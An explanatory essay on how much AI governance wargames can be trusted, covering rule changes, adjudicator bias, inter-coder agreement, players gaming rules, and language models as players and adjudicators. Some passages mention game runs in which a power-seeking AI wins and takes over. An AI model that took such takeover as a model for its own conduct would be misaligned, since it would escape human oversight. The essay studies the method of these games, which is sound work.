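MIT and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan fought with conventional weapons. According to MIT's *Flagship Games*, they added nuclear weapons and ran the new version 15 times. Because the rest of the game stayed much the same, analysts can compare the two versions to get some idea of what the nuclear weapons changed.

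The Intelligence Rising team made a similar change in 2023, when it added a "policy tree" of possible measures for governing advanced AI. It left the runs that used the tree out of the study, which keeps the 43 runs comparable. But the excluded runs could test one of the twelve patterns, the facilitators' observation that players on government teams struggled to think of inventive regulation. If players with the tree regulated earlier and better, the earlier groups had probably lacked a list of options. The pattern would then be better evidence of what a tired player can invent in 20 minutes than of how governments behave, since governments have staff to draw up options.

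The team could also test the refusal to delay by letting the game run for two more turns after the first deployment. If some teams then chose to wait, the final turn was part of the reason that nobody had done so before. The team could test the broken treaties too. In runs with a treaty, facilitators had the option of secretly asking each team whether it was complying or trying to cheat, and a player may take that question as a hint that cheating is expected. Facilitators could ask it in a randomly chosen half of these runs and let teams in the rest announce secret violations unprompted.

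#### A different brief

A role's brief tells a player what their character wants and believes. One person played in two runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise in which the governments had different briefs, and published an account of both. In one run, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in the other run, where China was the worried and competent government and considered an AI catastrophe and American dominance equally unacceptable.

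The player's explanation is that the United States has more to bargain with. If talks fail, it can still win the race at some risk of an AI takeover, so China will agree to almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. In the run where the United States wanted a pause, China could not win support for a counterproposal even from economic partners such as Brazil. In the other run, China put all its resources into catching up in computing power and was ahead on safety, but had nothing to offer an uninterested American government.

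This is a better use of two runs than playing the same scenario twice. It suggests that a catastrophic race is not inevitable in the exercise and that much depends on which government worries. But the brief was not the only difference between the runs. The exercise draws the AI's goals at random, much as dice set the AI's values in Adler's run, and in the second run the AI was very power-seeking, though within some ethical limits. Another participant thought that China could have pushed harder for an early deal, so the result may also have depended on how the China team played.

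If the brief made no difference and each side won half the time, these two results would still come up one time in four. The organisers could keep the AI's goals the same and run each brief several times. If the humans won all three runs with a worried America and lost all three with a worried China, a split that complete would happen by chance one time in 20. With four runs of each brief, a complete split would happen by chance one time in 70.

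#### The escalation in the animal welfare games

Sentient Futures reports that all of its runs ended with the United States and China escalating towards war, and concludes that great-power rivalry pushes animal welfare aside. The animal scenario had only two runs, and even if they were independent, two out of two would be compatible with a true escalation rate as low as 22%. But they were closely related, because the same organisation ran both, with guidance from the people who made the AI Futures exercise.

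Others besides the exercise's designers expect such a conflict, and Intelligence Rising also often ends in one. Agreement between games is more convincing than agreement between runs of one game, but it is less convincing when the designers read the same forecasts and recruit from the same circles. By contrast, the Robot Insurgency groups all wanted a back channel to China, though nobody in the room was playing China.

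Sentient Futures could test how much its conclusion depends on the rivalry by starting one run with a pause agreement already in force and giving the American team the worried brief from the AI Futures exercise. If the governments still ended up near war, the pattern would be much more convincing. Otherwise, the animal advocates could see what their campaigns can achieve when governments are calmer, and they might find that officials still neglect animals.

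### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

Comparing runs requires deciding what happened in each, and two people can read the same notes differently. One might classify a failed attempt to steal research as an attack on the leader, and the other as ordinary spying. Researchers deal with this by coding, which means sorting what they observe into defined categories. An organiser would write the definitions before anyone looks at the records. One definition might be "a team that is behind uses military or cyber power to stop or steal the leader's most advanced project." Two people who neither designed nor led the game would then code the records separately, also noting whether a player's choice, a facilitator's ruling, a die or the script caused each case.

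Their agreement needs correcting for luck, because two people who guessed would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa does this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of runs on which the coders agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that kappa is the proportion of agreement left after removing chance agreement. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

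Here is an invented example with 40 runs.

| | Coder B: attack | Coder B: no attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: attack | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Coder A: no attack | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The coders agree on 12 + 18 = 30 of the 40 runs, so Po is 0.75. Coder A sees an attack in 45% of runs and coder B in 40%, so by chance both would say "attack" in 0.45 × 0.40 = 18% of runs and "no attack" in 0.55 × 0.60 = 33%. Pe is therefore 0.51, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.49, or 0.49. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how well doctors agree about broken shoulders, points out that these boundaries are arbitrary. The coders should discuss the ten runs they disagreed about, tighten the definition, and try again on runs they have not yet coded.

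Kappa can be low when an event is rare, even if coders agree on almost every run. Suppose each coder thinks that a team delayed deployment in one run out of 40, but they pick different runs. They agree on 38 runs, or 95%, but the agreement expected by chance is slightly above 95%, so kappa is just below zero. For this reason, *Inter-rater reliability of three standardized functional tests*, a study of examinations for back pain, reported percentage agreement next to kappa. Some researchers also give a version adjusted for how common the event is, which *Inter-examinerreliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine* describes as more robust. With two categories, this version is twice the observed agreement minus 1, or 0.90 here. If both coders found no delay in any run, kappa would be zero divided by zero, so it is undefined for the most striking result from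 Intelligence Rising.

A high kappa means that two coders agreed, but they may both be wrong. Two coders who share the designers' worries could agree perfectly that an ambiguous cyber operation was an act of desperation. Coders also cannot recover what the notes leave out. If they worked from the 17 forms that the Intelligence Rising facilitators filled in, they would be coding the facilitators' summaries. Many of the runs took place on Google Slides and Discord, and if the Intelligence Rising team kept those files, they would be a much better source. Coders could start with the messages that players exchanged after the facilitator offered their team a delay. A team that wrote about its rivals' next moves was probably responding to the race, while one that wrote about the time left or the dice was probably responding to the game.

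## How a convincing game can teach a false lesson

Even if coders agree on what players did and why, a lesson drawn from the game may be false in the real world. A lesson is valid if it holds outside the game. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) judge a game's validity by how far its process and results represent real problems rather than problems that only the game created.

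Researchers often distinguish internal from external validity. Internal validity concerns causes inside the game, such as whether a treaty collapsed because one side cheated or because of a bad dice roll. External validity concerns whether those causes would have the same effects in the real world, such as whether cheating would wreck a real treaty in the same way. A game can make its own causes clear and still mislead players about real ones.

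Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), a working group of experienced wargamers, suggested in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". They noted three conditions nearly always present in scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce individual experiments exactly. They saw all three in wargaming, but added that this does not prove anyone is cheating. One of their working tests of validity is that the sponsor accepts the game as valid. They call their tests necessary but insufficient, and this one is weak because a deceptive game may win a sponsor's acceptance more easily than an honest one.

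### When the adjudicator's theory becomes the result

The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately chose their game's fast pace of AI progress, but an adjudicator's beliefs can shape a run without anyone intending it. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that the usual ways of deciding outcomes become unreliable when a game explores a new problem with little data, partly because people assume adjudicators are impartial controllers when they are in fact "dominant players".

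A small difference in an adjudicator's beliefs can have a large effect by the end of a run. Suppose a facilitator has to decide in each round whether a treaty to slow AI development survives. One facilitator gives it a 90% chance per round and another gives it 70%, and nobody knows who is closer to the truth. The treaty survives four rounds in 66% of the first facilitator's runs (0.9⁴) and 24% of the second's (0.7⁴). Two groups of players could behave identically and leave with opposite beliefs about treaties.

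Written rules make rulings more consistent, but they can also preserve a mistaken theory. In an appendix to *Wargame Pathologies*, Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College recalls a large student game in which the players commanding friendly aircraft kept complaining about their results. The staff discovered that the computer model treated tactical aircraft as only 25% effective at night. That figure dated from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and nobody had corrected it in later updates. The students noticed the problem because they knew what aircraft could do, but players in an AGI game have no such experience to draw on.

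Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, found older examples in declassified games. In its 1896 rules, the British Army told umpires that a frontal cavalry attack on artillery would bring heavy losses but "should not be considered impracticable". The army had tried one in 1854, in the Charge of the Light Brigade, and gained nothing. The rules also allowed charges against infantry to succeed, but such charges almost always failed in the opening battles of the First World War. Some have linked these games to the army's poor start in the Boer War, but Curry says nobody has researched the connection.

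Organisers may miss an adjudicator's influence if they check only how often players succeed. Epstein's test of AI judges also included a panel of four different models, which reversed the rulebook's outcome for 40 of the 378 actions. Because the panel turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279.

Adjudicators also decide what happens between turns. Rubel warns that when umpires skip ahead to save time, they have to assume many decisions the players would have made, and the game becomes partly a story the umpires tell. Each round of Intelligence Rising covers two years, so its facilitators have a lot to fill in.

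### Players who learn the rules instead of the subject

Some winning moves work only because of how a game is built. NAVTAG, a computerised game that the US Navy used for training, ran in two-minute turns and switched to 30-second turns when missiles were approaching. Weuve and colleagues describe an officer who kept the ship's radar off until the turns became shorter, then turned it on and shot at the missiles. The officer was right that shorter turns meant missiles were approaching, but a real ship gets no such signal, so waiting for one would be dangerous.

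Players who lose faith in a game may also start playing for points. Frank (2011), in *Unexpected game calculations in educational wargaming*, studied 81 Swedish military cadets who spent three days playing a commercial computer wargame near the end of a course on war. In pairs and threes, the cadets fought a battle around Monte Cassino in Italy, one side playing NATO and the other its opponent. Frank recorded more than 440 hours of video and analysed five sessions closely to find moments when the computer's results surprised the players.

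In one session, a small NATO reconnaissance troop destroyed an entire artillery battalion. One of the players who lost it, whom Frank calls Larry, kicked the table and called the game a joke. Twenty minutes later, he was talking about using his own reconnaissance troops because they apparently had "superpowers". In the last turn, he and his partner stopped trying to fight like officers, grabbed whatever ground would score points, and won a minor victory.

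Larry's complaint was reasonable. The battalion was wiped out every time Frank replayed the turn, because the designers had given it too few troops for protection and had not expected anyone to attack with a reconnaissance unit. Larry might have learned something false about artillery if he had trusted the result, but he rejected it and learned how to score in the game.

Another group handled a disaster better. Its three cadets attacked even though the game had warned them that their chances were very poor, and they lost all their most important mobile units. Frank never got such a bad result when replaying the attack, so they had also been unlucky. With no instructor nearby, they compared the attack with an earlier round and worked out that the enemy units had been supporting one another. After allowing for luck, they concluded that they should have dug in.

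The players on the winning side of such surprises never asked why they had won. Unexamined wins are probably the greater danger for an AI governance game. If launching an advanced AI without finishing the safety work has a 30% chance of disaster, 70% of the teams that try it will see it go well and have little reason to ask whether they were lucky. Frank chose five sessions in which at least one unit had been destroyed, covering only 11 cadets, so the study shows how players can react to a strange result but not how often they do.

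Frank recommends that an instructor deal with a strange result as soon as it happens and return to it in the debrief. By the debrief, Larry had already spent the rest of the battle playing for points.

### Foreign governments as the players imagine them

A player who acts as a foreign government has to guess how its leaders think. Weuve and colleagues warn against mirror imaging, in which players assume that the other side reasons as they do, and against the opposite mistake of following the accepted account of the enemy's doctrine too rigidly. They recommend special preparation for anyone who plays the opponent.

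*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a December 2023 game at George Mason University about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The crisis begins when an American destroyer breaks down and Chinese forces block the ships sent to help it. Two committees ran the American response separately, one made up of people and the other played entirely by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The same human team played China against both. The human committee threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait, and China backed down. The AI committee tried to calm things down, and China attacked two of Taiwan's outlying islands to prepare for an invasion.

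Jaffer and Jones suggest that the human committee's aggressive signals deterred China and that the AI's caution encouraged it. But Americans were playing China, and the report acknowledges that they may have been mirror imaging. They may have backed down at the point where they thought an American would. The China team also heard some of the human committee's conversations, and each version ran only once. An official who concluded from the game that firmness stops Beijing would be relying on what a few Americans at a Virginia university thought Beijing would do.

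Players may not realise how little they know. In *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, Downes-Martin (2009) takes the psychological finding that the least competent people tend to overrate themselves and applies it to wargames. Such overconfidence is a particular problem when a game deals with new ideas. Even an expert on China may not solve it, because one who insists on a single theory of Chinese policy could follow doctrine too rigidly.

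### Strong impressions and weak evidence

A run can also change what players believe simply because it was exciting. Suppose a player thinks there is a 20% chance that a typical AI company would hide a dangerous capability from its government. In the game, the company does hide one, a rival steals it, and a war follows. Afterward, the player puts the chance that a typical company would do this at 60%.

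We can check this change by converting the percentages into odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and 60% is 3 to 2, which is six times higher. By Bayes' rule, the change is justified only if the events of the game were six times as likely in a world where companies hide such things as in one where they don't. If the company's written brief told its player to keep secrets, the game would probably have gone the same way in either world, and the player should still say 20%. The war made the story more memorable, but it isn't evidence about whether companies hide things.

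A player can also learn from such a story without raising their estimate of how likely the event is. Someone who had never thought about theft from a company that keeps secrets now has a new possibility to look into. The mistake would be to think the theft more likely just because they had imagined it.

### Three views of what a game is for

Wargamers disagree about how much these failures matter because they disagree about what a game should achieve.

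Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, American wargame designers, argued in a 2011 essay that a game works because players take in its events as they would real experience, which prepares them to make decisions. An official in a real crisis may have a few minutes to act and no time to read a report. Nobody has lived through an AGI crisis, so a game may be the only way to practise for one. On this view, a false rule does limited harm, because players mostly take away habits such as asking who has the authority to act.

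Military history gives this view some support. Curry compared the US Naval War College's 1936 game rules with the war in the Pacific. The rules and scenarios were built around a decisive battle between big ships, fought mostly by day. They gave aircraft a minor role and left out convoys. In the war, air power dominated and most gun battles took place at night. Yet Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, told the college in 1950 that nothing in the war had surprised the navy except Japan's suicide attacks. Nimitz may have remembered the games generously, but he is unlikely to have praised them so highly if he had found them useless.

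In the Second World War, a British team that taught convoy escorts to fight submarines could correct its game using reports from captains who had used its tactics at sea. AI governance games have no regular reports like these. If games shape officers as deeply as *Professional Knowledge through Wargames and Exercises* argues, they can teach bad habits as well as good ones.

Edward Parson, a policy scholar who has used games to study climate change, and RAND's AGI team treat games as a way to find questions. Weuve and colleagues' phrase for this is "issues raised, not lessons learned". This approach suits a subject that nobody understands well, because a question can be worth asking even if the story that prompted it is unrealistic. For example, players of Robot Insurgency may wonder who can legally order a company to shut down its robots, and a lawyer can then find out. One run may be enough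 to raise the question, and the facilitator's bias does less harm because the answer comes from outside the game.

This view also answers one of Rubel's sharpest criticisms, that a directed discussion is not a wargame and cannot demonstrate anything because no events take place in it. Robot Insurgency is close to a directed discussion, but that matters little as long as its reports present the game only as a source of questions. However, one of those questions, the attacker's identity, was built into the scenario, and a scenario can also fail to prompt other questions.

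Andrew Reddie and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2018 that researchers should run wargames as controlled experiments. Their online game about nuclear crises let them change the countries' weapons and compare how players behaved. The strongest argument for this approach is that people draw conclusions about causes from games whether or not the designers want them to. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls war gaming "inherently a method of research" whatever people use it for. Anyone who plans to claim that a treaty prevents an AI race would do better to run many games with a treaty and many without one, and assign players at random.

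Weuve and colleagues object that a wargame is closer to history than to science, and that analysts should study why players made their decisions. A controlled experiment can establish causes inside a game, but the game may have to be so simplified that the result no longer applies to governments. If the game's rules for treaties are wrong, running it a thousand times will give a precise result that doesn't hold for real treaties.

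| | Perla and McGrady | Parson and RAND | Reddie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Players decide better in a later crisis | Someone investigates a question that nobody had asked | A difference between two versions appears again with new players |
| Changing the rules | Whenever players stop believing in the game | Between runs, to open up new questions | Only as a planned difference between versions |
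| Repeating runs | With the same players, for practice | With different players, until no new questions appear | With new players and the same rules |

Suppose an organiser planning 20 runs discovers after the second that the rule for treaties is unrealistic. A designer who wants to give players a lifelike experience would overrule it on the spot, since players who see an absurd result may give up on the game as Larry did. A designer looking for questions would fix it before the next run and note what the players had found wrong with it. An experimenter would have to either finish the series with a bad rule or throw away the first two runs.

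Repeating the game causes a similar conflict. Frank's cadets played their battle three times and swapped sides. This is good practice, but an experimenter could not treat the third round as fresh evidence about how people respond to the situation. A RAND analyst might feel that the tenth identical run wasted two hours of officials' time.

One event is therefore unlikely to satisfy all three. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, advises organisers never to mix a seminar wargame, an experiment and a real-world exercise, because there will be too many variables to analyse any of them properly. A programme of games can do better. An organiser could use a few loose runs to find questions, turn one of them into an experiment with fixed rules, and then have officials practise in a version that reflects the results. The experiment takes the most resources. A writer for CIMSEC, a maritime security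 organisation, says that several games with the same rules might show how different factors affect one another, but that it is hard to mount so many.

### Language models as players and adjudicators

Language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, can make wargames much quicker to repeat. Hogan and Brennen's *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) presents Snow Globe, a program in which models can play every role and adjudicate. In one test, a model played a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, while a small group of people would have needed 20 minutes or more.

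In another test, models played the leaders of two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that both wanted the same province. Hogan and Brennen told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (a "dove") or to put the national goal first even if that meant starting a war (a "hawk"). They ran each combination 20 times. Fighting broke out in one run with two doves, four with a dove and a hawk, and 14 with two hawks.

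If the instructions made no difference, a gap as large as the one between four and 14 would occur by chance less than once in 200 attempts, and a gap as large as the one between one and four about one time in three. Twenty runs were therefore enough to show that replacing the second dove with a hawk mattered, but not that replacing the first did. Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw frequencies. The leaders who fought most were the ones whose instructions permitted them to start a war, so the result mainly shows that the instructions worked and can't show how often hawkish leaders go to war.

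The models also made some poor rulings as adjudicators, which usually repeated earlier text or departed from the players' plans, often by inventing new ones. Epstein found that a panel of newer models never answered "not sure" in 1,511 individual rulings, although its members could do so for any action. How much they disagreed with one another also did not predict which of their outcomes would differ from the rulebook's. An organiser therefore cannot rely on AI adjudicators to flag unreliable rulings.

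The second George Mason game, NSI's Arctic exercise of November 2025, shows how instructions can lead players to a false lesson about a country. A version of ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and officers from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had moored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect it, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, banned some oil exports, complained to the United Nations and released staged footage. The attachés recognised this mixture of pressure and deniability, and it led them to disagree over how firmly to respond.

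The AI playing Russia never threatened to use nuclear weapons or acted out of proportion. Russia experts thought it too logical and measured. The organisers list the escalation penalty in their instructions as a likely cause, because it rewarded caution. A player who concluded that Russia reliably stops short of open conflict may have learned this from the penalty.

The AI also made factual mistakes. It justified a "safety zone" with a 1974 convention that does not provide for such zones, and the Latvian attaché pointed this out. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. A game master had checked its moves for obvious errors, but these got through. Less expert players might have believed them.

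The AI that played alone in the pilot at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre that same month also handled the story better than the rules. This is a problem for a teaching game because players notice a muddled story more easily than a broken rule. Today's models would probably get more facts right than the older ones used in the George Mason games, but they would still act on whatever penalty for escalation the organisers wrote.

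#### What repeated runs can show

Repeated runs with models are most useful for testing the game itself. They can show whether the rules make one outcome almost inevitable, which rule has the greatest effect, and how much a result depends on the adjudicator. They can also reveal rare faults. If a loophole shows up in 5% of runs, an organiser who runs the game 13 times with people has about an even chance of missing it (0.95¹³ = 51%). With 100 model runs, that chance falls to 0.6%. The designer should tell some of the models to win by any means the rules allow, because a model playing a sensible admiral may never try what the NAVTAG officer did.

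Models can also help find questions. In the Taiwan game, the AI committee proposed plans for evacuating civilians and countering propaganda that the human committee had not considered. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if someone had suggested them.

Model runs cannot show what people learn from a game. An organiser cannot use them to predict whether an official will find the scenario believable, get angry at a ruling, remember the lesson two years later or act on it at work. Hogan and Brennen themselves say that the main benefit of having people play is what the players learn. Model runs can help an organiser decide which version of a game to test on people, but they cannot replace the players or the comparison group in a test of learning.

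An outcome's frequency across model runs is not its probability in the real world. If 700 of 1,000 runs end in war, the chance of a real war could still be 1%.

### Checks before anyone acts on a lesson

#### A second adjudicator

An organiser can ask someone who did not help design the game to sit in as a second adjudicator. Before each important ruling, both adjudicators privately write down the odds they would give. Suppose the facilitator gives a treaty a 40% chance of surviving and the second adjudicator gives it 75%. If they then roll 60 on a 100-sided die, the treaty fails under the facilitator's odds but survives under the second adjudicator's. The game continues with the facilitator's ruling, but the after-action report should say that the treaty's collapse depended on whose odds were used.

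The second adjudicator should hold different views about AI from the first. If both expect very fast progress, their agreement shows little. It also helps to have the facilitator rule again on some of the same actions a few weeks later, because people may disagree with their own earlier rulings. Downes-Martin and colleagues advise against letting the sponsor adjudicate and favour an independent review board, so an organisation that sponsors its own game would need to bring in an outsider.

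This check measures how much the result depends on the adjudicator, but it cannot show who is right. It also shows only the immediate effect of each ruling, because players who had seen the treaty survive would have made different choices afterwards.

#### Publishing the rules behind the outcome

For each main lesson, the after-action report should give the rule, brief or ruling that led to it. In the treaty example, the entry might read: "The treaty collapsed in round 3. The facilitator gave it a 40% chance of surviving because China had built a secret data centre, and the die showed 60." A reader who thinks 40% is too low can then dispute that estimate.

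Epstein proposes a similar statement for any evaluation that relies on an AI judge, covering how much freedom the judge had, which model it was, how often it changed its ruling on a second attempt, and how many rulings support each conclusion. When an AI plays a role in the game, the report should also describe the instructions it was given. NSI did this, so readers can connect the caution of its AI-played Russia with the penalty for escalation in the instructions.

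Organisers who worry that players will exploit rules they have seen can publish the detailed rules after the last run, but they should still explain the likely odds during play. Weuve and colleagues say that players who know the range of possible results are more willing to accept an unlikely one as bad luck.

#### Asking which lessons would survive a different rule

At the end of the debrief, each player writes down their most important lesson from the game. The facilitator then names the rules that most shaped the run and describes a plausible alternative, such as a treaty with a 90% chance of surviving each round. The players write down whether they would still believe their lesson, and why.

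A player who wrote "treaties with China always collapse" may realise that the belief came from a handful of dice rolls. Another may say that the lesson still stands because real negotiators have struggled to verify what happens inside data centres. That reason comes from outside the game and can be checked. A lesson that players still defend may nonetheless be false, because they may have believed it before they arrived. The organiser should therefore compare their answers with what they wrote before the game.

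The organiser should ask the winning teams the same question, especially any that launched an unsafe AI and got a lucky roll. Those teams could start by working out how many of ten such launches would have ended in disaster.
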